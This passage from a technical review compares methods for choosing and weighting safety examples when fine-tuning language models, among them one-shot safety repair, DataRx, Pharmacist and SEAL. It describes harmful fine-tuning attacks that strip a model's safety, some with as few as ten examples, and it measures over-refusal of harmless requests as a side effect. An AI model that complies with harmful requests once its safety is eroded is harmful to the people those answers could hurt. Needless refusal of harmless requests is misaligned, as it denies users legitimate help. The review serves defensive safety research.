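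The real weight was probably much smaller. To save memory, the training run split each batch into 32 micro-batches of three examples and combined their gradients. If the code applies the formula to each micro-batch, a safety item usually shares its micro-batch with two ordinary examples. It then has about $3\lambda$ times the weight of a typical ordinary example, or 27 times when $\lambda$ is 9. That would give the 100 safety items about 12% of the total weight, although they make up 0.5% of the data. Safety and ordinary examples use different loss functions, so the safety items' share of the influence on the model may differ from 12%.

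Lu and colleagues searched for a good value of $\lambda$ separately for each number of safety items. For LLaMA 7B with the semantic loss, $\lambda$ multiplied by the number of items comes to 830, 850, 1,200 and 900. The weight on each remaining item rose as they removed others, so the total stayed roughly constant. The method is data-efficient partly because each item gets more weight when there are fewer of them.

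The likelihood penalty used the same separate averages and had its own search for $\lambda$, so a difference in weighting can't easily explain the gap between 5 and 55 harmful answers. The choice of loss probably explains it, although the penalty may have been a poor baseline. The printed formula uses the probability of the whole answer. If an answer has 50 tokens, each with a probability of 50%, the whole answer has a probability below $10^{-15}$, and the penalty has almost no gradient. But the penalty did make the models safer, so the code probably averages over tokens, as does ORPO, the preference-training method the penalty was adapted from.

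Safe demonstrations appear to have had neither a separate average nor a tuned $\lambda$. They were ordinary training examples in the same mixture, and Lu and colleagues list values of $\lambda$ only for their own two losses. The gap between 5 and 80 harmful answers therefore reflects differences in at least the loss, the kind of data and the weight. Separating these effects would require training on 100 safe demonstrations with separate averages and a tuned $\lambda$. Without that comparison, the result doesn't show that unsafe answers teach a model more than safe ones.

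Lu and colleagues also found that over-refusal rose with safety along the same curve as it did with safe demonstrations, even though the method's training data contains no refusals.

### Restoring safety with one example

Models that have already had safety training need far less safety data. In *Safety at One Shot*, Zhang, He and colleagues (2026) took five such models and damaged their safety by fine-tuning them, in one test on 100 harmful requests with helpful answers. They then trained each model for ten epochs on a single safety example, except GPT-4.1, because OpenAI's fine-tuning service requires at least ten examples. The single example pairs a question about how to bypass system security checks with a short refusal that tells the user to follow security guidelines.

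| Model | Attack success rate before damage | After 100 harmful examples | After repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 0.0% | 95.2% | 0.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.5% | 95.5% | 0.0% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 23.6% | 98.5% | 16.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 12.1% | 98.8% | 10.0% |
| GPT-4.1 (ten examples) | 0.0% | 96.4% | 0.0% |

The repair barely affected the models' performance on the tasks they had learned. Fine-tuning on GSM8K raised Llama-3.1's attack success rate from 1.5% to 7.6% and its accuracy from 76.7% to 84.9%. After the repair, the attack success rate was 0% and the accuracy was still 84.9%. The method also worked when the harmful data contained 1,000 examples instead of 100, and when that data included the same question about security checks with a harmful answer.

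Zhang, He and colleagues chose a single safety example from 256 candidates. They looked for one that would bring the model's answers to harmful prompts close to those of the original model while keeping its answers to task prompts close to those of the fine-tuned one. This is the extreme case of hard selection, where one candidate gets a weight of 1 and the other 255 get 0. But most of the gain did not depend on which example they chose. In Llama-2-7B-Chat, even the least effective example they report, a refusal to write malware, cut the attack success rate from 95.2% to 16.4%. General refusals that name no particular crime worked best, cutting the rate to between 0.0% and 0.3%.

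The order of training matters more for comparisons with weighting. One example mixed into a set of 20,000 would have 0.005% of the weight. Here, the model trains on it alone, after everything else, so it has all the weight in the last phase. That is heavier than any of the example weights discussed so far, although it lasts for only ten updates.

Zhang, He and colleagues suggest an explanation: nearly all refusals push a model in the same few directions. If so, a model would learn little more from 256 refusals than from one. The gradient for each weight matrix is itself a matrix, which singular value decomposition splits into directions ranked by strength. For a safety example, the 20 strongest directions held between 86% and 95% of the gradient's squared size, depending on the model. The directions for one general refusal also overlapped strongly with those for the average gradient of all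 the candidates, at 0.75 to 0.94 on a scale from 0 to 1.

The low rank on its own is weak evidence. The gradient of a weight matrix on a single example can't have more independent directions than the example has tokens, so any short example will have a low-rank gradient, whatever it teaches. The overlap between examples is more informative. Stronger evidence still comes from Zhang, He and colleagues, who changed damaged models directly along the 20 strongest directions, with no further training, and brought their safety back to the level before the harmful fine-tuning. If the change was too small, the models stayed unsafe, and if it was more than about 1.2 times the standard size, they began to refuse harmless requests.

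They also prove that gradient descent reaches a loss within $\varepsilon$ of the minimum in a number of steps of order

$$r\,\frac{\ell}{\mu}\,\log\frac{L_0 - L^*}{\varepsilon},$$

where $L_0$ is the starting loss, $L^*$ is the lowest possible loss, $\ell$ limits how sharply the loss curves and $\mu$ measures how steep it stays away from the minimum. The effective rank $r$ is roughly the number of directions in which the loss curves strongly. The number of parameters does not appear, which fits their finding that Llama-2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters all recovered within ten epochs. But the proof assumes that $r$ is small. They infer this from the gradients and do not measure the curvature itself.

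A simpler reason why restoring safety is easier than creating it is that fine-tuning can leave a model able to recognise harmful requests, as Cao and colleagues found with harmless data. A single refusal example may therefore be enough to reconnect that ability to refusing. The base models that Bianchi and colleagues used had never learned to refuse, so they had no such connection to restore.

The results for Mistral and Qwen support this reading. Their attack success rates fell only to slightly below their original levels, while the same treatment brought the Llama models' rates to zero. If one example could teach safety from nothing, Mistral's rate should have fallen below 16%. Earlier safety training seems to set the limit, so the result is useful to a company that fine-tunes a well-aligned model and much less useful to one that starts from a base model or has a new policy to teach.

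It is also unclear how well the repaired models distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones. Zhang, He and colleagues checked helpfulness with task scores and two general benchmarks, which do not test for over-refusal. In one of the examples that restored the Llama models to 0%, the user asks to hear something bad and the assistant replies that it doesn't understand the question, which is not a proper refusal. In a sample answer, a repaired model declined to help with a pipe bomb and then told the user to follow safety guidelines, much as the training example had. A model that had learned to give this reply to anything alarming would score just as well on the harmful prompts. Adding more safety examples improved safety only a little and noticeably lowered task accuracy.

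### Harmless requests in the safety set

A safety set can also teach a model when not to refuse. If every short, blunt request in the training data comes with a refusal, the model may learn to refuse such requests in general. *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026) describes this problem in its own data, where almost all short requests beginning with words like "Write" or "Explain" came with refusals. To fix this, a language model rewrote such requests into harmless ones of the same form, keeping sensitive words where they sounded natural.

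Li, Yu and colleagues built a small dataset around the same idea. Less Is Safer has 2,400 examples: 1,200 harmful requests with safe answers, and 1,200 harmless requests that sound harmful, with helpful answers.

They chose the harmful requests from TRIDENT-Edge, a public set of 19,000, with a sparse autoencoder. This is a network that breaks a language model's internal state into many separate features, such as one for biological weapons. They counted a feature as safety-related if it was active more often in safety data than in Alpaca. For feature $j$, active in a share $p_j$ of the prompts, the score is

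$$\log\frac{p_j^{\text{safe}}}{1-p_j^{\text{safe}}} - \log\frac{p_j^{\text{gen}}}{1-p_j^{\text{gen}}},$$

apart from a small constant that prevents division by zero, and a positive score marks the feature as safety-related. They then picked prompts one at a time, always taking the one that added the most new safety features per word. Without the division by length, the procedure favoured long prompts, and a model trained on its choices gave more unsafe answers to simple harmful questions.

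For the harmless half, a language model rewrote requests from an over-refusal benchmark to sound more dangerous until a safety classifier flagged them. The same model, acting separately as a judge, checked that the rewrites were still harmless. A professional reviewer found 91% of a sample of 200 suitable.

Li, Yu and colleagues first trained Llama 3.1 8B on Alpaca, so that it could follow instructions but had no safety training, and then on each dataset separately:

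| Safety data | Unsafe answers | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Less Is Safer, 2,400 | 4.4% | 27.7% |
| Only selected harmful requests, 2,400 | 2.1% | 56.5% |
| Only harmless requests that sound harmful, 2,400 | 27.4% | 18.1% |
| Random sample of TRIDENT-Edge, 2,400 | 2.3% | 52.1% |
| All of WildJailbreak, 262,000 | 10.8% | 28.5% |

Less Is Safer had the best combined score of all the datasets compared. It also had the best score on a second model, Qwen3.5-9B-Base. It has less than 1% as many examples as WildJailbreak, which also contains harmless requests, but training on it led to fewer than half as many unsafe answers and about the same over-refusal.

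Most of this advantage seems to come from the harmless half rather than the careful selection. The selected harmful requests and the random sample of the same size, both from TRIDENT-Edge, gave similar results. Selection lowered unsafe answers by 0.2 points and raised over-refusal by 4.4 points. Mixing in harmless requests cut over-refusal by about half but raised unsafe answers by 2.3 points.

Selection did help in another experiment, with 1,200 examples from a related set, TRIDENT-Core. It lowered the unsafe rate on all six safety tests compared with a random sample, in one case from 19.7% to 10.0%. Li, Yu and colleagues did not report over-refusal for that experiment, so part of the improvement may come from the model refusing more requests of every kind. A random mixture of 1,200 harmful and 1,200 harmless requests would be the fairest baseline for Less Is Safer and for any method that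 gives safety examples individual weights.

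## Choosing the safety examples that teach the model most

A developer who can add only a few dozen safety examples can often choose them from a public pool of thousands. Choosing them is a form of hard selection. For the Less Is Safer dataset, careful selection worked little better than a random sample from the same pool. The choice matters more when the examples in a pool teach different things, or when some of them are bad.

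### Refusals balanced across kinds of harm

Pham and colleagues tested which safety examples best keep a model safe during fine-tuning. They used WildGuard, a safety classifier, to sort their pool of 2,483 examples into four types:

| Type | Request | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal of a harmful request | Outline steps to steal from Starbucks | Declines and recommends legal ways to get things |
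| Safe answer to a harmful request | Research religions with customs considered intolerable to others | Answers, with a call for respect |
| Refusal of a harmless request | Research the laws on store robberies in Kentucky | Warns that robbery is a crime |
| Helpful answer to a harmless request | Demonstrate how to cook something | Asks what the user would like to cook |

Many people would call the request about religions harmless, so the sorting is only as good as the classifier.

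They then fine-tuned LLaMA 2 7B on 20,000 everyday instructions plus 50 random examples of a single type, repeating this for ten random draws per type. The models trained on refusals of harmful requests were consistently the least harmful, and helpfulness stayed about the same.

Their selection method, behaviour-aware sampling, keeps only these refusals and balances them across kinds of harm. A language model labels each example with one or more harm categories, and the simplest version of the method draws equally from each category at random. Another version picks the most typical examples, meaning those whose embeddings lie closest to their category's average. The two versions gave similar results. These are the attack success rates for the random version, with and without the restriction to refusals:

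| Safety examples added | Random choice | Balanced categories | Balanced categories, refusals only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50.7% | 49.5% | 46.9% |
| 100 | 38.7% | 37.1% | 31.4% |
| 150 | 27.4% | 23.4% | 20.4% |
| 250 | 14.4% | 13.3% | 11.9% |
| 500 | 8.7% | 8.4% | 7.8% |
| 1,000 | 7.1% | 6.4% | 6.3% |

With no safety data, the rate was about 58%. At 100 examples, balancing the categories lowered it by 1.6 points compared with random choice, and keeping only refusals lowered it by another 5.6 points. At 150 examples, the same two steps lowered it by 4.0 and 3.0 points.

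Adding more examples helped much more than choosing them well. If results with random examples change at a steady rate between 150 and 250 examples, 150 chosen examples work about as well as 200 random ones. From 500 examples onwards, the margins of error for chosen and random examples overlap. Careful selection is therefore mainly useful to a developer who can't get another fifty examples.

The headline result overstates the method's efficiency. In *How to Fine-Tune Safely on a Budget*, the conference version of the same work, Pham, Thalanki and colleagues (2025) report that adding 0.05% more data reduced harmfulness by 41%. The matching result in their tables needed 100 examples, which is 0.5% of 20,000. The reduction is also measured against using no safety data, which gave an average harm score of 2.37 on a scale from 0 to 4. The method lowered the score to 1.39, but 100 random examples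 already lowered it to 1.84, a reduction of 22%.

The advantage over random choice also appeared in four other models, though it was sometimes tiny. With 100 examples, the harm score fell from 0.83 to 0.70 in Llama 3 Instruct and from 0.72 to 0.70 in Mistral.

A developer can also generate refusals instead of searching for them. Pham and colleagues took about 3,000 harmful requests with unsafe answers from BeaverTails, a large public dataset, and had GPT-4o mini replace the answers with refusals for about $0.70. Random samples of these refusals gave lower attack success rates at every sample size than random samples of the pairs that BeaverTails labels safe. The two sets contain different requests as well as different answers, so the refusals may not explain the whole improvement.

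### Comparing each refusal with the model's own answer

Behaviour-aware sampling does not account for what the model can already do. A refusal probably teaches a model little if the model would have refused anyway. Zhang and colleagues tested this with harmful requests from another public dataset, Aegis. They split the requests into those a model refused and those it answered unsafely, and gave every request the same one-sentence refusal as its training answer. In all three models they tested, training on the requests the model had answered unsafely led to a lower attack success rate than training on those it had refused. The training answers were identical, so the difference must come from the requests.

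Their method, DataRx, replaces this two-way split with a score for each candidate. It starts with 100 refusals of harmful requests and 100 unsafe answers, drawn in pairs from 20 categories of harm. DataRx runs each request and answer through the model and records the model's internal state at the last token, which is a list of numbers for each layer. At layer $l$, the average over the refusals is the refusal centre, $C_r^l$, and the average over the unsafe answers is the compliance centre, $C_c^l$.

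For any request and answer, written together as $d$, with state $h^l(d)$ at layer $l$, the refusal score is

$$s^l(d) = \cos\bigl(h^l(d), C_r^l\bigr) - \cos\bigl(h^l(d), C_c^l\bigr).$$

The cosine measures how closely two lists of numbers point in the same direction, with a maximum of 1. A positive score means the answer looks more like a refusal than compliance. DataRx averages the scores over all layers to get $R(d)$, which avoids having to pick the most important layer.

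Each candidate in the pool has a request $x$ and a reference answer $y^{\text{ref}}$. The model writes its own answer, $y^{\text{own}}$, to the same request. The candidate's final score is the gap between the two:

$$R(x, y^{\text{ref}}) - R(x, y^{\text{own}}).$$

DataRx keeps the candidates with the largest gaps, up to the budget.

Take a made-up model with two layers and a candidate whose reference answer is a refusal:

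| Answer | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference answer | 0.80 − 0.66 = 0.14 | 0.75 − 0.59 = 0.16 | 0.15 |
| Model's own answer | 0.68 − 0.74 = −0.06 | 0.62 − 0.72 = −0.10 | −0.08 |

The gap is 0.15 − (−0.08) = 0.23. If the model had refused on its own, with an average of 0.14, the gap would be only 0.01, and DataRx would probably not select the candidate.

Zhang and colleagues give real cases with similar numbers. When asked how to deface Mount Rushmore, the model warned that this was illegal but still made harmful suggestions. Its answer scored −0.10 and the reference refusal scored 0.14, so the gap was 0.24. For a question about robbing the Louvre, the model's own refusal scored slightly higher than the reference, so the gap was −0.02.

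### When safety data is worse than none

Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned models separately on seven tasks, including mathematics, medical questions, code and translation. They added one safety example for every 100 task examples, which comes to between 69 and 102 safety examples. These are the average attack success rates for Llama3-8B-Instruct across the seven tasks:

| Safety examples added | From BeaverTails | From Aegis |
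|---|---|---|
| None | 20.24% | 20.24% |
| Random choice | 59.23% | 7.50% |
| Longest answers | 50.19% | 53.74% |
| Rewritten in the style of the task data | 20.46% | 6.07% |
| Refusals balanced across categories | 27.89% | 6.04% |
| DataRx | 13.70% | 4.31% |

Adding random examples from BeaverTails nearly tripled the attack success rate compared with adding no safety data. Even the balanced refusals chosen by Pham and colleagues' method left the model less safe than fine-tuning on the task alone. Of the methods tested, only DataRx made BeaverTails useful for this model.

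The probable cause is that BeaverTails contains many unsafe answers. Its creators labelled each question-answer pair as safe or unsafe so that researchers could train classifiers and reward models on both kinds. Zhang and colleagues describe the dataset as noisy but don't mention removing the unsafe pairs before sampling at random. If unsafe pairs got in, some of the "safety data" trained the model to give unsafe answers. Very few would be enough to do damage. Zhang, He and colleagues describe earlier work in which ten harmful examples, repeated over five epochs, compromised one of OpenAI's GPT models.

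The lowest-ranked DataRx candidates show the same problem. In one, the user asks how to slip an insect into someone's food. The model refused on its own, but the reference answer began to explain how to do it. The gap was −0.27. Training on this example would teach the model to stop refusing the request.

A selection rule can also do worse than random selection from the same dataset. Random examples from Aegis reduced the attack success rate to 7.50%, but with the longest answers the rate was 53.74%. Refusals are usually short, so this rule probably selects against them. The examples that DataRx ranked highest mostly had short answers.

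The damage also depends on the task data. With random BeaverTails examples, the attack success rate rose from 16.5% to 79.2% after training on WinoGrande, a test of common sense, but hardly changed after training on English–Chinese translation (14.0% to 13.8%). So a developer can't assume that a safety set that worked with one task will work with another.

### How much the model's own answer adds

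Most of DataRx's large gain on BeaverTails comes from avoiding bad examples. Like Pham and colleagues, Zhang and colleagues chose only from refusals of harmful requests, so the fair comparison is with balanced refusals rather than a random sample. Switching from random choice to balanced refusals lowered Llama 3's rate by 31 points, and switching from balanced refusals to DataRx lowered it by another 14. So more than two thirds of the total improvement came without any comparison with the model's own answers.

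With Aegis, the steps were 1.5 and 1.7 points. Two thirds of DataRx's lead over balanced refusals came from one task, code generation, where the rate was 15.0% with DataRx and 23.1% with balanced refusals. DataRx did better on all seven tasks with both pools, so its advantage is probably real, but on most tasks with Aegis it was less than one point. Zhang and colleagues report no repeated runs with different random seeds.

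Even the last 14 points on BeaverTails may not come entirely from the model's own answers. DataRx also favours reference answers that look strongly like refusals, and this alone could remove mislabelled or half-hearted ones. To separate the two effects, Zhang and colleagues picked the top 100 examples once by the reference answer's refusal score alone and once by the full gap. Using the gap lowered Llama 3's average attack success rate from 6.7% to 3.2% with BeaverTails and from 3.4% to 0.7% with Aegis. Across three models and both pools, it always lowered the rate, by 0.9 to 5.1 points. Zhang and colleagues do not name the task data used in this test, so these rates can't be compared with the 13.70% and 4.31% above.

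Mistral-7B-Instruct had weak safety to begin with, and choosing safety examples carefully did not fix that. After fine-tuning on task data alone, it gave unsafe answers to 78.8% of harmful prompts. When Zhang and colleagues added examples chosen with DataRx from the BeaverTails dataset, the rate fell to 62.4%. When they used examples from Aegis instead, it fell to 37.8% with random selection and 30.0% with DataRx. Switching datasets helped Mistral far more than choosing well within either one.

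Some of the published figures are inconsistent. A later table in the paper gives Llama 3 averages of 17.19% and 5.48% for DataRx, instead of 13.70% and 4.31%, but the individual task results support the lower numbers. Zhang and colleagues also report that adding safety data generally changed task accuracy by no more than about two points. But for both Llama 3 and Qwen2.5, the DataRx accuracies with BeaverTails and with Aegis are identical to two decimal places on six of the seven tasks. Models trained on different safety examples would rarely match so exactly, so one set of figures may be a copy of the other.

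Zhang and colleagues also tested DataRx on a pool of safety examples generated automatically by GR-SAP. Llama 3 had an attack success rate of 12.0% when fine-tuned with random examples from the pool, and 3.4% when DataRx chose the examples. A developer who can easily generate safety data may therefore still benefit from choosing which examples to use.

### Adding more of the chosen data

Zhang and colleagues also varied the proportion of safety data while fine-tuning on GSM8K, and measured over-refusal with XSTest. Models that became safer generally also refused more harmless requests. Pham and colleagues saw the same trade-off. Neither group compared selection methods at equal over-refusal, so a method may look better partly because its model refuses more of everything.

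Larger proportions of random examples from BeaverTails made the models less safe. Choosing the examples with DataRx mostly prevented this. With Aegis, a small amount of safety data sharply reduced the attack success rate, but adding more sometimes raised it again. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the selected examples cover too few kinds of harm, so the model overfits to those. Raising the weight of a small safety set carries the same risk of overfitting.

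The scoring rule may contribute to this narrowness. DataRx scores each candidate separately, so if a model often fails on requests about vandalism, many similar vandalism examples could rank near the top. Choosing the examples with the largest gaps in each category of harm would combine DataRx with the balancing of Pham and colleagues, but Zhang and colleagues don't report testing this. They also weight every chosen example equally. The gap could be used to weight examples instead of selecting them, but this is untested.

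The choice of safety examples seems to matter less when safety training comes after task fine-tuning. Fine-tuning on database queries raised Llama 3.1's attack success rate to 18.5%, and the one-example repair by Zhang, He and colleagues then reduced it to zero without lowering accuracy on the queries. A developer who controls the order of training may gain more from putting the safety examples last than from ranking them.

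### Choosing data for the original safety training

The methods so far are for choosing examples to mix with the task data. A company that trains its own model can also choose the data for the original safety training, often called alignment data, so that the model stays safer when users fine-tune it later. Here the scarce resource is usually training time, since the company may have many thousands of examples.

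Liu, Mu and colleagues (2025), in *Pharmacist*, learn a weight for each alignment example by simulating an attack. Each example $i$ has an adjustable score $u_i$, which determines its weight:

$$\gamma_i = \frac{e^{u_i}}{\sum_j e^{u_j}}.$$

The method takes one training step with these weights from a lightly trained model, $\theta_0$, followed by one step towards harmful behaviour:

$$\theta_1 = \theta_0 - \eta \sum_i \gamma_i \nabla \ell(\theta_0; z_i), \qquad \theta_2 = \theta_1 - \alpha \nabla h(\theta_1).$$

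Here $h$ is the loss on 200 harmful requests with unsafe answers, and $\alpha$ is the strength of the simulated attack. The method then measures the loss of $\theta_2$ on safe answers to the same 200 requests, and adjusts the scores $u_i$ to reduce it. This gives more weight to examples that help the model stay safe after the attack. The exact adjustment needs second derivatives, which take a lot of computation, so Liu and colleagues replace them with a constant.

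The learned weights only rank the examples. Liu and colleagues keep the top 5,000 of 11,604 BeaverTails examples, train Llama 2 7B on them with equal weights, and then fine-tune it on 1,000 examples, of which between none and 30% are harmful. They also tested the method on a second alignment dataset, RepNoise-Refusal, by keeping 2,500 of its 5,018 examples. These are the average attack success rates after fine-tuning on GSM8K:

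| Alignment data | BeaverTails | RepNoise-Refusal |
|---|---|---|
| All examples | 62.1% | 25.9% |
| Random choice | 65.1% | 29.5% |
| Least similar to the task data | 76.7% | 29.3% |
| Pharmacist | 61.6% | 25.9% |

Pharmacist improved on random selection by about 3.5 points with each dataset. Using RepNoise-Refusal instead of BeaverTails improved results by about 36 points, even though RepNoise-Refusal has fewer than half as many examples. As with Mistral and DataRx, using a better dataset helped far more than choosing the best examples from a poor one.

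The main benefit of selecting examples, rather than using all the data, was faster training. Training on the selected BeaverTails examples took 1.3 hours instead of 3.0, but the selection itself took 3.9 hours, so it saves time overall only if the company reuses the chosen set. For the other two models Liu and colleagues tested, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen2.5-7B, training on all the data produced slightly safer models.

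The advantage over random choice also depends on the settings. With 10% harmful data, Pharmacist gave an attack success rate of 61.3%, compared with 65.1% for random choice. Liu and colleagues tried five other values of the attack strength $\alpha$, and three of them did worse than random choice. The results showed no clear trend as $\alpha$ increased. Without the simulated attack, at $\alpha = 0$, the rate was 64.3%. However, Pharmacist beat random choice at every proportion of harmful data, in all three models and in combination with four other defences. Pharmacist probably helps, but by less than the best setting suggests.

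The "least similar" rule, TaskVary, keeps the alignment examples that least resemble the later task data. It comes from *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-Tuning* (Hsiung, Pang and colleagues, 2025), which links the loss of safety to similarity between the alignment data and the task data. To use TaskVary, a company would have to know the users' data in advance, which it often can't when it trains one model for many customers.

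In the tests by Liu and colleagues, TaskVary did no better than random choice with RepNoise-Refusal and much worse with BeaverTails. With BeaverTails it gave a rate of 76.0% even when the later fine-tuning data was clean, so the selected examples may have taught little safety to begin with. TaskVary selects only by similarity, and in a mixed-quality pool the least similar examples can also be poor ones. The results show that dissimilarity alone is a poor guide to which examples to keep, but they come from a competing method's paper and don't disprove the link between similarity and lost safety.

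Similarity may even help when the safety examples are part of the fine-tuning data. Zhang and colleagues tested a method that rewrites safety examples in the style of the task, and with Aegis it lowered Llama 3's attack success rate from 7.50% to 6.07%. The two findings can both be right. Later training on similar data may overwrite refusals the model learned earlier, but if the model learns the task and the refusals together, refusals in the task's style may carry over better to requests in that style.

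If the useful safety examples depend on the task, they may also change during training. DataRx and Pharmacist choose examples once, at the start, while vulnerability-aware alignment adjusts the influence of alignment examples as the model learns. *Two to Tango* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduces DualSelect, which chooses safety examples again at each epoch, favouring those with a high loss and with gradients that oppose the current task updates. In safety comparisons with an ordinarily fine-tuned model, DualSelect beat the strongest existing method by at least 5.1 points on average. But it also discards about a tenth of the task data and adds the gradient of the chosen safety examples to every update, so the repeated selection accounts for only part of the gain.

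## Learning weights for task data from a small trusted safe set

Adding safety examples, even well-chosen ones, does not remove the harmful answers in a customer's uploaded data. A company can also give low weights to uploaded examples that conflict with its trusted safe set. SEAL, a method by Shen and colleagues, learns these weights through bilevel optimisation, which solves one optimisation problem inside another.

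### SEAL's two nested problems

The inner problem is fine-tuning with example weights. Each of the $N$ task examples $z_i$ has an adjustable score $u_i$, and the softmax function turns the scores into positive weights that sum to one:

$$w_i = \frac{e^{u_i}}{\sum_k e^{u_k}}, \qquad \theta^*(u) = \arg\min_\theta \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i\,\ell(\theta; z_i).$$

The outer problem looks for the scores that make the resulting model, $\theta^*(u)$, fit the $M$ safe examples $s_1, \dots, s_M$ as well as possible:

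$$\min_u \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} \ell(\theta^*(u); s_m).$$

If training on a task example makes the safe answers less likely, lowering its weight reduces the outer loss.

Solving this directly would mean repeating the fine-tuning after every change to the scores, or working with second derivatives, which take too much memory in a large model. SEAL instead puts both problems into one loss, with a penalty strength $\kappa$ between 0 and 1:

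$$\min_{u,\theta}\;(1-\kappa)\frac{1}{M}\sum_m \ell(\theta; s_m) + \frac{\kappa}{N}\Bigl[\sum_i w_i\,\ell(\theta; z_i) - \min_{\theta'}\sum_i w_i\,\ell(\theta'; z_i)\Bigr].$$

The term in square brackets measures how far $\theta$ falls short of the best fit to the weighted task data. It is zero only when $\theta$ solves the inner problem, and a larger $\kappa$ enforces this more strictly.

To estimate the bracket, SEAL trains two copies of the model. The safety-aware copy, $\theta$, trains on both the safe set and the weighted task data. The task-only copy, $\hat\theta$, trains on the weighted task data alone and stands in for the minimum. At each step, SEAL draws a task example $z_j$ and changes the scores by

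$$u \leftarrow u - \alpha\,\bigl[\ell(\theta; z_j) - \ell(\hat\theta; z_j)\bigr]\,\nabla_u w_j,$$

where $\alpha$ is the step size. The difference in the bracket is the loss gap. When the gap is large, the example is hard to fit for a model that also has to fit the safe data, so its score falls. A negative gap raises the score.

Once the scores are final, SEAL keeps the highest-ranked task examples, usually the top 80%, and fine-tunes the original model on them with equal weights. The learned weights are used only for ranking, and the safe set is not used in the final training.

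### One update, and what the cheaper version measures

Suppose four task examples have a weight of 0.25 each and the step size is 1. SEAL draws a harmful one, on which the safety-aware copy has a loss of 2.4 and the task-only copy 0.8, a gap of 1.6. The derivative of a softmax weight with respect to its own score is $w_j(1-w_j)$, so the example's score falls by 1.6 × 0.25 × 0.75 = 0.30. The derivative with respect to any other score is $-w_j w_i$, so the other three scores rise by 1.6 × 0.25 × 0.25 = 0.10. After the softmax, the harmful example has a weight of 0.183 and the others have 0.272 each.

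Running two copies of a large model is expensive, so Shen and colleagues also give a version without the task-only copy. It assumes that a large enough model could fit every task example with zero loss. The subtracted term then disappears, and the safety-aware copy's loss takes the place of the loss gap. Here is what each version would do to three made-up examples, starting from equal weights each time:

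| Task example | Loss, safety-aware copy | Loss, task-only copy | New weight, two copies | New weight, one copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful answer | 2.4 | 0.8 | 0.183 | 0.155 |
| Easy harmless answer | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.245 | 0.210 |
| Hard harmless answer | 2.4 | 2.3 | 0.245 | 0.155 |

With two copies, only the harmful answer loses much weight, but with one copy the hard harmless answer loses just as much, because ordinary difficulty affects the update in the same way as a conflict with the safe set.

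Shen and colleagues used the one-copy version in their experiments. According to their appendix, the penalty strength started at 0 and rose by 0.02 or 0.03 per epoch for two or three epochs, so it never exceeded 0.09, and the safe set had more than 90% of the weight in the safety-aware copy's training. The formula also multiplies each task gradient by $w_j$, which averaged about 1/112,000 in the main experiment, though the code may rescale these weights. The safety-aware copy was therefore close to a model trained on the safe set alone, and SEAL was close to a much simpler filter that fine-tunes a model on the safe set and then drops the task examples with the highest loss. Shen and colleagues did not include that filter among their baselines.

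### What SEAL achieved

The task data in the main experiment combined 90,000 ordinary instructions from SlimOrca, a public dataset, with 22,000 potentially unsafe exchanges from Anthropic's collection of attacks. The safe set was just as large, with 112,000 further SlimOrca examples, and consisted of ordinary instructions rather than refusals.

GPT-4 compared each model's answers with those of a model fine-tuned on all the task data. These are the percentages of comparisons that the Llama-3-8B-Instruct models won, on two safety tests and one test of the task:

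| Method | Anthropic dialogues (safety) | HEx-PHI (harmful requests) | SlimOrca (task) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random 80% of the data | 50.8 | 56.3 | 50.8 |
| DSIR, 80% | 57.6 | 54.0 | 55.8 |
| All data plus 2–3% safety examples | 58.0 | 64.5 | 54.2 |
| SEAL, 80% | 60.2 | 69.3 | 53.9 |
| SEAL plus safety examples | 67.2 | 77.3 | 53.9 |

DSIR is an older method that keeps the examples whose words and short phrases are most typical of the safe set. The safety examples follow the recipe of Bianchi and colleagues. Adding them without SEAL gave an average of 58.9 over the three tests, slightly below the 61.1 for SEAL alone, and combining the two gave 66.1. Filtering the task data and adding refusals therefore seem to help in partly different ways.

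A win rate of 69% measures how often one model's answer was judged better than the other's. It does not give the attack success rate, because a losing answer is not necessarily unsafe. In one comparison that Shen and colleagues print, both models decline to explain how to steal a company's data, but the losing answer goes on to mention online tutorials.

Part of the benefit came from training on less data. In a test on Merlinite-7B, a model derived from Mistral, keeping a random 80% of the task data improved the safety score by 5.0 points over using all of it. Keeping the 80% that SEAL ranked highest improved it by 15.7 or 19.1 points, depending on which smaller model was used to learn the weights. When only 20% was kept, random selection improved the score by 15.2 points and SEAL's selection by 14.2 or 14.5. A random fifth contains the same proportion of harmful examples as the full set,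 but only about 4,400 of them instead of 22,000, and training on it takes a fifth as many steps.

SEAL's gain also nearly disappeared when the task data had no harmful examples. In a test on Llama 2 with only harmless instructions, its average win rate was 51.5%, compared with 50.8% for random choice. Most of SEAL's advantage in the main experiment therefore seems to come from discarding harmful data.

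### When the model can fit every example

The zero-loss assumption behind the one-copy version also limits what the weights can do. A model that fits every task example perfectly solves the inner problem for any set of positive weights, so a weight makes a difference only if it is exactly zero.

In *Bilevel Data Curation for LLM Fine-tuning*, Xiao, Xuan and colleagues (2025) call a task example useful if some model with the lowest possible loss on the safe set also fits that example perfectly. They assume that at least one task example is useful and that no model is optimal for both the safe set and the whole task set. Under these assumptions, any best solution of the two nested problems puts all its weight on useful examples. A softmax can't produce a weight of exactly zero from a finite score, so their notation allows scores of minus infinity.

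This ideal solution is hard selection. The theory also gives no reason to prefer one useful example to another. Putting 99% of the weight on a single mathematics problem is as good as spreading it evenly, since the model can fit the safe set perfectly either way.

If the safety-aware copy fitted all the task data, every loss in the one-copy update would be zero and the scores would stop changing. In practice, training lasts only two or three epochs and stops well before this point. The method ranks the task data using the losses that remain. Some remain because the data conflicts with the safe set, and others because training was short. Longer training would remove more of the latter.

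It's also doubtful that the models could have reached zero loss. Shen and colleagues justify assuming they could by pointing to full fine-tuning, where the parameters far outnumber the examples. But for Llama 3 they used LoRA with 6.9 million trainable parameters, about 62 per task example, and each example contains many tokens to predict. Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that without the assumption, a developer may have to estimate the lowest achievable loss by extra training and subtract it, much as the two-copy version of SEAL does.

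### Weights from transport distance

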